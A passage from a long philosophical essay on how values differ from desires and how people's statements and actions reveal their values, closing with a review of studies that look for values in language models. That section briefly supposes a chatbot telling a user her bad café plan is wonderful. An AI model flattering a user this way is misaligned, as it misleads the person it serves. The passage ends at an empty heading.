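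Another commenter had a simpler explanation for the bad advice about ageing. People badly want to know what is healthy, so somebody will offer an answer even if nobody knows enough to give a good one. Thousands of years ago, people made up stories about the moon because they wondered about it, although the question of what the moon is has nothing to do with values. No particular answer needs to be good at spreading, because the question keeps coming up. That fits Wentworth's anecdote well, since it is the question that recurs in room after room. The commenter added that some health claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, are well connected to other facts.

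A third objection concerns the word "mostly". One commenter accepted that value claims are more likely to be parasitic than claims about physics, but saw no good evidence that most of them are. This seems right. To show that most are, Wentworth would need a broad sample of value claims and a way to judge each one, but his main evidence comes from a field where the claims are factual. Commenters also mentioned popular value claims that benefit the people who hear them, such as "save up your money" and "wash your hands".

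Even a claim that is useless to the listener may benefit the speaker. In *Beware Value Talk*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people discuss values on grand topics such as politics and religion largely to look good and show their loyalties. For example, someone who declares at dinner that loyalty matters above all may gain a friend without informing anyone. If Hanson is right, much talk about values helps people get something they care about, though not what they are supposedly discussing.

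### Which values the claims fail to promote

According to Wentworth, value claims mostly survive "not by promoting our terminal values", the things people value for their own sake. He therefore needs some account of what those are, because it is hard to count how many claims promote values that nobody has yet identified. But *The Ambiguity of "Human Values" Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) uses "values" only as a placeholder.

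Leaving the distinction undefined does no harm in the case of health. Nearly everyone values being healthy, however values are defined, so a useless supplement fails them under any definition. The same holds for many false promises. A commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* observed that an idea can change what people do by changing their picture of the world, without changing what they care about. For example, a movement may promise its followers a reward after death that appeals to wants they already have. If the promise is false, it satisfies none of those wants.

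The cherry example is more difficult. Suppose the claim about yellow cherries catches on in a small town, and Lena moves there not caring about cherries. Her new friends admire people who eat yellow cherries. She starts bringing them to picnics, comes to love them, and is proud of knowing the growers by name. Two years later she wants to eat yellow cherries, wants to go on wanting to, and would refuse a pill that removed her taste for them.

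If values are endorsed desires, Lena now values eating yellow cherries. Byrnes's theory, which traces most endorsement to approval, implies that such cases are common. He writes in *Social drives 2* that people can end up caring deeply about almost anything because others care about it. They may also criticise anyone who doesn't share the enthusiasm, to show the people they admire which side they are on. Lena didn't have this value when she first heard the claim, and she acquired it because the claim spread to her.

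"People in this town value yellow cherries" has become true because people went round saying that the cherries were good. By Wentworth's measure, which is also about what people value, the claim has improved. It did nothing for Lena in her first month, and now it helps her and her friends get something they value for its own sake. None of this makes eating cherries virtuous, and a moral realist would say that Lena's fondness for them has no bearing on that.

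Wentworth could reply that we should judge a claim by the values people had before they heard it. The claim about the cherries would then still be parasitic, since Lena had no use for them when she arrived. But the rule would also count it as parasitic to teach honesty to a child who doesn't yet care about it. If people learn most of what they endorse from one another, most moral education would be parasitic too.

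A better rule would be to judge a new value by its effect on everything else the person values. Honesty helps Lena keep her friends and her job. The cherries cost her a little money each summer. A new value that made her lose both her friends and her savings would be a bad one to adopt, even if she warmly endorsed it afterwards. This rule gives sensible results, but they are a matter of degree, and it gives no reason to expect most value claims to do badly.

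If values are endorsed desires and people learn endorsement from each other, Wentworth's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. His practical advice is more defensible, because someone who hears that a thing is wonderful can still ask whether anything they already care about gives them a reason to start caring about it.

### Rules that people absorb and rules that they put up with

Many claims spread through a community without becoming part of everyone's values. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly distinguishes several ways a person can relate to a norm, an often informal rule about what is appropriate, required or forbidden. He describes a driver who loves speed but stays below the 55-mile-an-hour limit to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or she reaches a stretch she knows has no police, she speeds up. Kelly calls the limit an incentivized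 norm for her. Once a person has internalized a norm, following it no longer depends on rewards or punishments in this way. People can also know a rule without any motive to follow it, as a historian may know everything about how the Spartans were supposed to behave.

The cherry town could contain all three. Lena has absorbed the norm. Her neighbour Otto dislikes cherries but brings them to picnics so that people won't talk, and he would stop if he moved away. A visiting journalist learns the custom and writes it down. All three have encountered the claim, but only Lena has a new value. Otto may still have reason to comply, because he values getting on with his neighbours.

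But a person can absorb a norm without endorsing it. Kelly describes internalized norms as largely automatic and unreflective, so that someone who wants to act differently often has to resist their influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* also says that children pick up many norms without anyone setting out to teach them. So a man who learned as a boy that decent people iron their bed sheets could feel guilty about creased ones and still think the norm is silly. If values are whatever moves a person to act, he values ironed sheets whenever he irons them, but he doesn't value them at all if values are endorsed desires.

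Kelly has a separate category, avowed norms, for rules that people deliberately adopt, such as giving up drink or writing in a journal for half an hour a day. These come closer to what Frankfurt and Watson had in mind, and Kelly thinks they probably rely on different psychological mechanisms. If so, a claim can make a person follow a rule and feel guilty about breaking it without creating a value in the endorsement sense.

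### A taste for crop tops

In his 2025 post *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth describes values as what people yearn for, an account his 2024 argument lacked. He traces the messages that make up Goodness to several sources. "Don't steal" helps people trust each other. Rules against picking one's nose come mainly from people who are easily disgusted, and "respect your elders" makes children easier to manage. He also suspects politics shapes some of the messages.

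In *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), Wentworth describes Goodness as a set of claims about what is good, and compares it to a religion whose useful parts people can keep without accepting the rest. He imagines a man called Albert who ignores Goodness and follows whatever appeals to him at the time. Albert may end up friendless, broke, in prison or very ill. Wentworth says that people need to comply with a nontrivial part of Goodness to satisfy their own values in the long run. Most value claims could still be useless, but this means we can't identify the useless ones by checking whether they inspire any yearning.

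Byrnes replied that the post leaves out norms that people have absorbed. He described a 12-year-old girl who has learned from older teenagers and her favourite celebrities that a crop top with giant sweatpants looks wonderful. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. She also has a cosy way of arranging her pillows at night, which she has never mentioned to anyone. Byrnes thought the post contrasted messages like the parents' with preferences like the pillows, and did not account for tastes like the clothes. The girl got her taste from other people, but she would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them, and if she imagines herself in the outfit she will feel exactly the yearning Wentworth describes.

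Wentworth answered that he wasn't denying that such cases exist. By his rule about direct attraction, the outfit is one of the girl's values, wherever she got the taste, unless she mainly wants to be liked. He wanted to distinguish her from people who tell themselves they value something because they think they should, when the feeling isn't there. Another commenter mentioned communists who yearned for communism so much that they would endure torture for it. Wentworth agreed that an idea that directly triggers such feelings has become part of a person's values, much as heroin can overwrite a person's values.

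This is a fair answer about the girl, but it weakens the 2024 argument. By Wentworth's own measure, a claim that makes people yearn for something has given them a terminal value, which the claim can then promote. Lena's cherries therefore raise the same problem whether we measure values by endorsement or by yearning.

His answer also makes the contrast between values and Goodness less sharp than the post's title suggests. One commenter compared the contrast to dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix. The same thing can belong to both categories, because "yearning" describes how a value appears in the mind, while "Goodness" describes where a message came from. Another commenter argued that social feedback trains people's yearnings throughout their lives, so the practical question is which influences to expose oneself to. Wentworth can accept this, and his wariness about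 letting popular messages change what people care about is one answer to that question.

It remains hard to tell whether an attraction is direct. Kelly's driver suggests the experiment of taking away the incentive to see what happens. The girl could spend a month on an island where nobody will see her clothes. But if Byrnes is right, she can still imagine the older teenagers' approval there, so the outfit will keep appealing to her. Suppose instead that her favourite celebrities switch to long skirts, and she loses interest in sweatpants within a week. Wentworth could say that she only ever yearned to be liked, or that she had a real value and it changed. His account provides no way to choose between these explanations, and in *The Ambiguity of "Human Values" Is a Feature, Not a Bug* he grants that Byrnes has made "pretty compelling" arguments that the account isn't fully right yet.

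### When a claim needs a definition

Serious accounts of values often agree on whether a value claim is true. When they all agree, the claim can leave the difference between values and desires undefined. To test a claim, we keep the facts fixed and change only the account. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly. "A man with no hair is bald" is true wherever we draw the line between bald and not bald, so we don't have to draw it first.

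The claim "It is worth washing your hands before you cook" is true on all four accounts, at least for nearly everyone. Washing removes germs that make people ill, and people endorse their wish to stay well, act on it, find illness unpleasant, and like the idea of themselves as healthy. Few moral realists would object to the claim either. A commenter's livelier version adds that people who don't wash are disgusting, which is a separate claim that the facts about germs alone don't establish.

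A claim can also pass the test by being false on every account. Somebody might conclude from Wentworth's posts that nobody really values what other people taught them to value. Lena is a counterexample on every account, so we can reject the claim without knowing what a value is. She endorses her taste for cherries and acts on it, the cherries attract her directly, and she likes the idea of herself eating them.

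"Most value claims don't promote anyone's values" fails the test. Suppose that out of 100 value claims, 35 help people get things they value on every account of values, like the one about washing hands, and 40 help nobody on any account. The other 25 are like the rule about ironing sheets, which people follow out of guilt while wishing they didn't care, and which does nothing else for them. If values are endorsed desires, those 25 don't promote values, so 65 of the 100 claims don't, and "most" is true. If values are whatever moves people to act, the 25 do promote values, so only 40 claims don't, and "most" is false.

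The failure depends partly on the numbers. If 70 of the 100 claims helped nobody on any account of values, "most" would be true however we classified the rest. Wentworth could therefore defend his conclusion either by counting such claims or by defining values, but so far he has done neither. One commenter asked whether "value claims are usually bullshit" is itself a value claim. It does at least have the two properties that Wentworth agreed should make us suspicious. People have a reason to care about it, because it is a warning, and few facts they already know could show it to be wrong.

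The test depends on which accounts are listed, since a new one could disagree with the rest. A claim can also pass the test and still be too weak to guide a decision. In the discussion of *Don't Use the Phrase "Human Values"*, one participant proposed using "human values" for the kinds of things a human-like mind can want. Someone replied that such minds can want chocolate cake, which doesn't settle how much cake matters compared with avoiding disease. "Some people value cake and some people value their health" is true on every account, but someone with diabetes looking at a dessert menu needs to know which matters more to them.

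## What people's words and actions show about their values

Psychologists usually try to find out what matters most to people by asking them. The most widely used questionnaires are based on a theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He identified ten kinds of value: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (justice for everyone and care for nature), benevolence (care for the people close to you), tradition, conformity and security. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides.

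Schwartz defines values as abstract goals that a person considers desirable. This is closer to Watson's view than to the view that values are whatever motivates people to act. In *Values and Behavior* (2017), Roccas and Sagiv describe a man with a strong need for security who wishes he were less anxious and more willing to take risks. The need motivates him, but they don't count it as one of his values.

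### How well broad statements predict behaviour

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's ratings of ten values with how often they did ordinary things that express those values. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

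Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms may explain the difference. Most people keep their promises to friends because everyone expects them to, so keeping a promise reveals little about how much someone values benevolence. Hardly anyone feels obliged to do dangerous things for the thrill, so people who do them probably want the thrill. Behaviour is a poor guide to values wherever people have other good reasons for it, as with Kelly's driver, who stays below the speed limit only to avoid a ticket.

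In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) found that people's ratings of a value were more closely related to their everyday behaviour among those who rated it as highly important. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Australian adults' behaviour one and two years later. So "honesty matters more to me than almost anything" is probably better evidence that someone values honesty than "honesty is fairly important to me".

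In much of this research, people report their own behaviour as well as their values. Someone who likes to seem generous may exaggerate both, which would make the relation between them look stronger than it is. *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, by Feldman, Chao and colleagues, avoided this problem by giving people a chance to lie. The researchers paid 135 online workers in India ten cents each to complete a survey, and said that the European Union had funded it and required a two-cent bonus for EU residents. They also told the workers that nobody could check where they lived, but the survey software recorded their location, so the researchers could tell that anyone who claimed to live in an EU country was lying for money.

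Workers who gave more weight to power and achievement were more likely to lie (*r* = 0.20), and those who gave more weight to tradition, conformity and security were less likely to lie (*r* = −0.20). Each correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in who lied. In the same researchers' meta-analysis of 12 samples, the correlations with *attitudes* to unethical conduct were somewhat larger, at 0.31 and −0.26. Ratings of benevolence and universalism had no clear relation to whether workers lied. Feldman and colleagues think this is because the lie did not hurt anyone in particular.

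### The wish to look good

People rate almost every value as important. Power usually gets the lowest average rating, but Roccas and Sagiv report that even power averages about 2.4 on a scale from −1 to 7, where 3 means "important" and −1 means "opposed to my values". Researchers therefore often look at how a person ranks a value against their other values. Anna's statement that she values honesty is weak evidence because nearly everyone would say it.

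People are also very satisfied with their own values. When Roccas, Sagiv and their colleagues asked students and other adults to rate this satisfaction, the average was above 4.3 out of 5. The participants had almost no wish to change their values, and saw them as closer to their ideal selves than their personality traits were. When people report their values, they may therefore be describing who they would like to be. That is a serious bias if values are whatever moves people to act, but it matters less if values are desires that people endorse, because who someone would like to be is closely related to what they endorse.

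In an experiment in the 1970s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach told participants that their fellow students rated a particular value higher than they did. The participants then ranked it higher than before. They may have been trying to fit in, or they may have come to care more about the value, and the rankings alone don't show which. Byrnes would expect the second to happen fairly often, since he thinks people come to care about what others admire.

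### Questions about a particular act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that psychologists often compared questions and acts that didn't match. Every act is of a certain kind and has a target, a context and a time. Ajzen and Fishbein held that an attitude, meaning how favourably someone regards a thing, predicts behaviour best when researchers measure both at the same level of specificity.

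The standard illustration is a 1979 study of contraception in which Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about their attitudes and found out two years later whether the women had used the contraceptive pill.

| What the women gave their attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
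| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

The most general attitude accounts for less than 1% of the variation in behaviour, and the most specific for about a third. Some of the women who approved of birth control but didn't take the pill would have used another method, and others would have been trying to have a baby, so not taking it didn't make them hypocrites.

This principle implies that "I should tell my sister the truth about this" will predict what Anna says about the café much better than "I value honesty" will. But the best predictor of an act isn't always the best evidence of a value. A woman may look favourably on taking the pill for the next two years because she has already decided to. A smoker who expects to enjoy a cigarette after lunch will probably have one, but his expectation doesn't show that he values smoking. Attitude scales usually combine liking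 something with approving of it, and so does a rater's choice between two chatbot answers. Anna's claim about telling her sister the truth is more useful because the word "should" at least suggests approval.

The principle also implies that broad statements should predict broad patterns of behaviour. Suppose that a value score has a correlation of *r* with each of *n* acts, and that any two of the acts have a correlation of ρ with each other. If we standardise the acts and add them up, the correlation between the score and the total is

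*nr* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

If a measure of a value correlates with each single act at *r* = 0.20, and the acts correlate with one another at ρ = 0.10, the measure correlates at about 0.53 with the average of twenty acts. Much of what makes a single act hard to predict, such as a bad mood or an awkward situation, averages out over many acts.

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between how important a value is to a person in general and how important it is to them at a given moment. To measure momentary importance, the researchers asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how much various values had mattered to them while they did it. Someone who values benevolence in general will tend to act benevolently when a situation calls for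 it, but not on every occasion.

Skimina and colleagues also point out that a real connection between a value and an act may not show up in a correlation, because the same act can express one value for some people and the opposite value for others. One man might give to charity out of concern for the poor, and another to impress his clients. Across a large group, these two connections can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even though each person's giving expresses a value.

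### Defending answers they never gave

People sometimes give reasons for choices they didn't make, which suggests caution about taking Anna more seriously because she explains at length why it would be wrong to mislead her sister instead of just saying so. In a study of choice blindness published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had turned down, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. On the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had.

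In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with either general moral principles or statements about current controversies. They then used a trick clipboard to replace two of the statements with their opposites, leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that it is wrong to do things that might harm the innocent could now apparently have agreed that it is sometimes permissible. When the experimenters discussed the answers with the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had originally said.

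These experiments show that people can produce good reasons for a view they didn't hold a few minutes earlier, so Anna's fluent explanation adds less evidence than we might think to the bare claim that she should tell the truth. The experiments don't show that the original ratings were meaningless, though. People may forget what they ticked, trust what is on the page, and then do their best to defend it. Nearly a third of the participants in the moral survey accepted neither reversal.

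Whether someone speaks before or after acting also matters. In *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values*, Fischer (2017) reviewed studies of public speeches, texts and collective rituals, and concluded that values often follow behaviour. If Anna says after praising the café that kindness matters more than honesty, she may be describing the value she acted on, or she may have adopted that view to justify herself. Her statements from before she praised it don't have this problem.

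### Goals and decision procedures

Since people's explanations are unreliable, it is tempting to ignore them and watch what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this can't be enough. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which represents how they get from what they want to what they do. The planner includes all the person's biases and lapses. Together the two produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

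*p*(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behavior and has to work out both what the person values and how they turn those values into actions, but many combinations of the two produce the same behavior. For example, Anna might always tell people the truth by email but, in person, always tell them what they hope to hear.

| What Anna wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To tell the truth | Does what she wants by email, but loses her nerve face to face and does the opposite |
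| To tell the truth by email and please people face to face | Always does what she wants |
| To deceive people | Does what she wants face to face, but bungles it by email and tells the truth |

All three rows predict the same behaviour, so watching Anna for longer would not show which one is correct. In the first row, her lie to her sister is a lapse caused by weakness of will. In the second and third, the lie is a success, and in the third her honest emails are the lapses.

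The same is true of any policy and any reward function. Some planner will turn that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether we can choose between pairs of planner and reward function by preferring the simplest. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

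Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. Any pair that fits a person has to contain enough information to reproduce everything they do. The description "she wants to do exactly what she does, and always does what she wants" needs hardly any more than that, so it is close to the simplest possible. A realistic description would also have to quantify the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a realistic planner would have to include this difference. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that realistic pairs are more complex, and call this a conjecture. But they prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner hardly changes the complexity. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants something from someone who wants the opposite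 and consistently acts against their own wants.

The description in which Anna always does what she wants is a formal version of the claim that values are whatever moves people to act. A rule that favours simple descriptions will tend to favour this one, but that isn't a good reason to accept the claim. The description is simple because it assumes that nobody ever fails to live up to their values.

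Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing as if he holds that pair. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is reasonable either way, even though she wants to win in the first case and lose in the second.

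We could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she still tries to win, most of us would conclude that she wants the money. But that conclusion assumes that she gets what she wants when nothing is hidden from her, which her behaviour alone can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how she reaches her decision, since estimating the odds from the cards takes a different algorithm from estimating them from Bob's manner. If Alice is human, we would first need to know what the relevant brain activity represents.

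Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because answering is also an action. We can learn from her answer only if we assume that people usually tell the truth about their aims when they have no reason to lie. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what a person is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think humans must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. But in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

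Behaviour is still useful evidence despite this result. Nobody seriously suspects that Anna's honest emails are failed attempts at deception, and we have good reasons not to, though those reasons come from outside the emails. We are much less sure whether she lost her nerve with her sister or did what she most wanted to do, because ordinary assumptions about people allow both.

Large surveys also show that good behaviour can have more than one kind of motive. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) combines four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. People with motives focused on others generally scored higher on prosocial attitudes and behaviour and lower on antisocial ones. People with self-focused motives, such as a desire for power, tended to score higher on both, though the link with prosocial outcomes varied widely between countries. Helping someone is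 therefore some evidence of caring about them, but people with self-focused motives help others too.

### Asking people about their own choices

One way to combine words and behaviour is to ask people how they made particular decisions. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) present a method for doing this in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* They adopt the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, and you look for one that is open and quiet enough for a close conversation. You care whether it is open only so that you can have dinner there, but you cherish the closeness itself, so looking for it reflects a value.

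They finally define a value more precisely as a set of criteria that a person often pays attention to together when choosing in a certain kind of situation. The person must also consider attending to these criteria part of living well. This second condition excludes most cravings. An addict may pay close attention to where he can buy drugs, but he usually won't think that doing so is part of living well. The definition is therefore closest to the endorsement accounts, though it also requires the person to use the criteria in choosing.

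On this definition, "honesty" covers several values. Klingefjord and colleagues describe one person who pays attention to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another who looks for ways their words could mislead the listener, and a third who notices whether what they are saying feels true to them. All three could say "I value honesty". The second would probably find it hardest to tell Anna's sister that her plan is wonderful.

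To identify these criteria, a chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and said what the answer should take into account. If they gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing it protected, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. The chatbot then summarised their criteria on a card, which the participant could correct.

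Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt the process represented them well. People who began with political slogans were just as likely as others to say their values expressed what they cared about. The values also seemed to apply beyond the question that prompted them. When participants chose which cards would be wise to use for their own question, they picked 38.2% of the cards written for it and 38.3% of those written for the other questions.

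Klingefjord and colleagues argue that these values are harder to fake than slogans, because people know what to pay attention to only if they have practised it. That is plausible, and asking about real choices brings the evidence closer to behaviour. But the participants' accounts were still statements, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone acted on their card. If people will defend moral opinions they never expressed, some will also approve a card that a chatbot wrote for them.

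In a published interview conducted by a chatbot, a woman was answering a question from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. She said that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. Although she was already a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She now thinks she has matured in her faith. Her values may have changed since college, or she may have already held the same value and would have failed to act on it.

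The chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christian users, explaining that encouraging anyone to follow another religion would violate her own faith. The chatbot tried twice to reassure her, but her final answer was still "Yes but only with fellow Christians." It then thanked her for submitting her value, apparently without changing the card. Her repeated objection is better evidence of her values than the card is, because it shows which users she would not apply the card to.

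### What Anna's lie should make us think

We can use Bayes' rule to combine evidence from a broad statement, a narrow claim and an act. Suppose Anna says she values honesty. Before seeing her sister, she tells us it would be wrong to call the café plan wonderful. Then she sees her sister and calls it wonderful.

Let H be the proposition that Anna values honesty, with a prior probability of 0.5. Suppose first that valuing honesty means endorsing one's desire to be honest. The following likelihoods are invented but roughly reflect the evidence on what people say and do.

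- She would say that she values honesty with a probability of 0.95 if H is true and 0.80 if it is false, because nearly everyone says it.
- She would condemn the lie with a probability of 0.80 if H is true and 0.30 if it is false.
- She would tell the lie with a probability of 0.30 if H is true and 0.60 if it is false, because people who value honesty also find it hard to disappoint a sister.

If we treat the three pieces of evidence as independent once we know whether H is true, the odds in favour of H are

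(0.5 / 0.5) × (0.95 / 0.80) × (0.80 / 0.30) × (0.30 / 0.60) ≈ 1.58

The probability that Anna values honesty rises from 0.50 to 0.54 after her general statement and to 0.76 after she condemns the lie, then falls to 0.61 when she tells that lie herself. We should still think it more likely than not that she values honesty, mostly because she condemned the lie.

That conclusion depends on who heard Anna condemn the lie. If she was talking to a friend who prides herself on being blunt, she might well have condemned it just to win the friend's approval. If we raise the probability that Anna would condemn the lie when H is false from 0.30 to 0.60, the final probability of H falls to 0.44.

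We might not learn much more if Anna kept lying to her sister. Suppose she has ten conversations like this with her sister and lies in eight of them. If each conversation were independent evidence, the probability that she values honesty would fall to about 4%. But they aren't independent, because the same fear of disappointing her sister could explain all eight lies, much as one addiction explained why Flanagan kept using drugs he had sincerely rejected. Eight lies to eight different people, about money, work and where she was on Saturday, would be much stronger evidence that she doesn't value honesty.

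The answer also depends on what we mean by valuing honesty. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the probability of the evidence if she values honesty in that sense, and the second is the probability if she doesn't.

| What "Anna values honesty" means | Says she values honesty | Condemns the lie | Tells the lie | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She endorses her desire to be honest | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.61 |
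| Honesty usually wins when it conflicts with her other motives | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Honesty is part of the best explanation of her rewards | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.55 |

Redefining a word changes only how the evidence relates to the hypothesis, not how likely Anna is to lie, so each pair in a column has the same average. If values are the motives a person usually acts on when motives conflict, the lie is the most important evidence and what Anna said beforehand matters little. If we mean only the motive she acted on this time, the lie makes the probability zero.

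On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the lie is weaker evidence of Anna's values than how she felt about it. Suppose her sister was delighted but Anna felt sick all the way home, and suppose Anna had a 70% chance of feeling sick if she values honesty and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The probability that she values honesty then rises from 0.55 to 0.81. If she didn't feel sick, it falls to 0.31. But she could also feel sick because she fears her sister will eventually find out, so we would want to know whether she would still feel sick if she were sure her sister never would.

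The numbers under Byrnes's theory would be similar to those for endorsement, since Anna's statements suggest that she likes seeing herself as an honest person. The theory also requires that honesty itself appeal to her, and her statements are weaker evidence of that. We could ask how she feels when someone else tells her sister the truth about the café. If she is glad that her sister knows, even though she gets no credit, she probably cares about more than seeing herself as honest.

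## What language models' words and actions show about their values

Since 2025, researchers have looked for values in language models, though most of these studies use the word "values" more loosely than philosophers do. They use methods like showing a chatbot the same bad business plan a thousand times, asking it in advance what it would say, and altering its internal workings to see what changes, although nobody can check whether the chatbot feels bad after calling the plan wonderful.

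### What counts as a value

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) looks for values in real conversations with Claude. Out of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, the study kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on judgement than on facts. It counts any consideration about what is good or worth doing as a value if it appears to influence a reply. For example, if a user complains that their job isn't what they signed up for and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses the value of personal agency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the labelling, and human reviewers who checked a sample found it accurate 98.8% of the time.

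The search turned up 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%. Many depended on the subject. Claude tended to bring up healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. It usually supported the values users expressed, but strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, typically when a request probably broke Anthropic's usage rules.

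This definition doesn't separate values from desires. Suppose Claude tells Anna's sister that her café plan is wonderful. A labeller could record encouragement as a value whether Claude has a settled policy of encouraging people who take risks or just a habit of pleasing users that conflicts with what it says about honesty. Almost any tendency counts as a value if someone can give it a respectable name. The study states that it isn't aiming for philosophical rigour, and that it infers values from patterns in replies without making claims about the model's nature. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but some entries, such as thoroughness and technical excellence, sound more like standards of good work than things anyone cares about.

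To protect users' privacy, the study counted only the values they stated outright, whereas for Claude it also counted values that its replies implied. Because the standards differed, the low figures for users (authenticity, their most common value, appeared in 3.8% of conversations) don't show that Claude is more concerned with values than people are.

### Which value wins

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested what models would give up for a value, which counting how often the value comes up doesn't show. It generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a reply has to favour one value over another, and gave them to twelve models. Models from different developers had systematically different priorities.

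In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (2026), Tim Hua and colleagues used 43,960 questions from this project to rank 3,302 values for each model. They treated each question as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to turn raters' choices into scores for chatbot answers. Respect for copyright, for example, ranked very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Grok-4.

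When fitted to 90% of the questions, the rankings correctly predicted answers to the rest 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. So some models have fairly stable priorities, at least across questions of this kind, but a single ranking hardly captures the priorities of others. The rankings also tended to hold up in longer conversations, though that test covered only 20 pairs of values.

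The models' value rankings failed to predict refusals. Hua and colleagues took requests that a model might or might not refuse, and rewrote them to appeal to values the model ranked highly. For example, Grok-4 ranked academic excellence highly, so they had a user who wanted insulting remarks about women drivers also boast about a calculus exam. These changes generally made no difference to whether the model refused. The researchers suggest that training has given models something like hard rules about refusing, which override their other priorities. A simpler explanation for the Grok-4 example is that someone who values academic excellence has no reason to help a good student insult people.

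### The same question from two sides

If a model has a stable view about sweatshops, it shouldn't condemn them to one user and defend them to the next. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) tested this in *VAL-BENCH* with about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why "you believe" that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the other why "you believe" that they are a necessary part of economic development. Another model then judged how far the two replies agreed, on a scale that converts to a score from 0 to 100.

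Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o 25 and GPT-4.1 23. A model with no training beyond predicting text scored 7, because it argued for whatever the prompt asserted. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, since a pair scores 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses one. But their own figures suggest that refusals explain less than this. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 68.8 overall, refusing both prompts in 15.1% of pairs and one prompt in 30.4%. Its average on the remaining pairs was therefore

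(68.8 − 15.1 − 0.5 × 30.4) / (100 − 15.1 − 30.4) × 100 ≈ 71

so it would have scored about the same without them. Claude models also often replied that they lacked the information to answer, which can make two replies agree without revealing any view about sweatshops.

A low score doesn't prove that a model has no view. The model may have treated "explain why you believe" as a request for a persuasive essay, which people can write for a side they don't believe in. But the prompts attribute a belief to the model, and a person who cared about garment workers would probably object to that before writing anything. A high score doesn't show that a model's values are good, since a model could consistently defend something terrible.

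### A value or a matter of style

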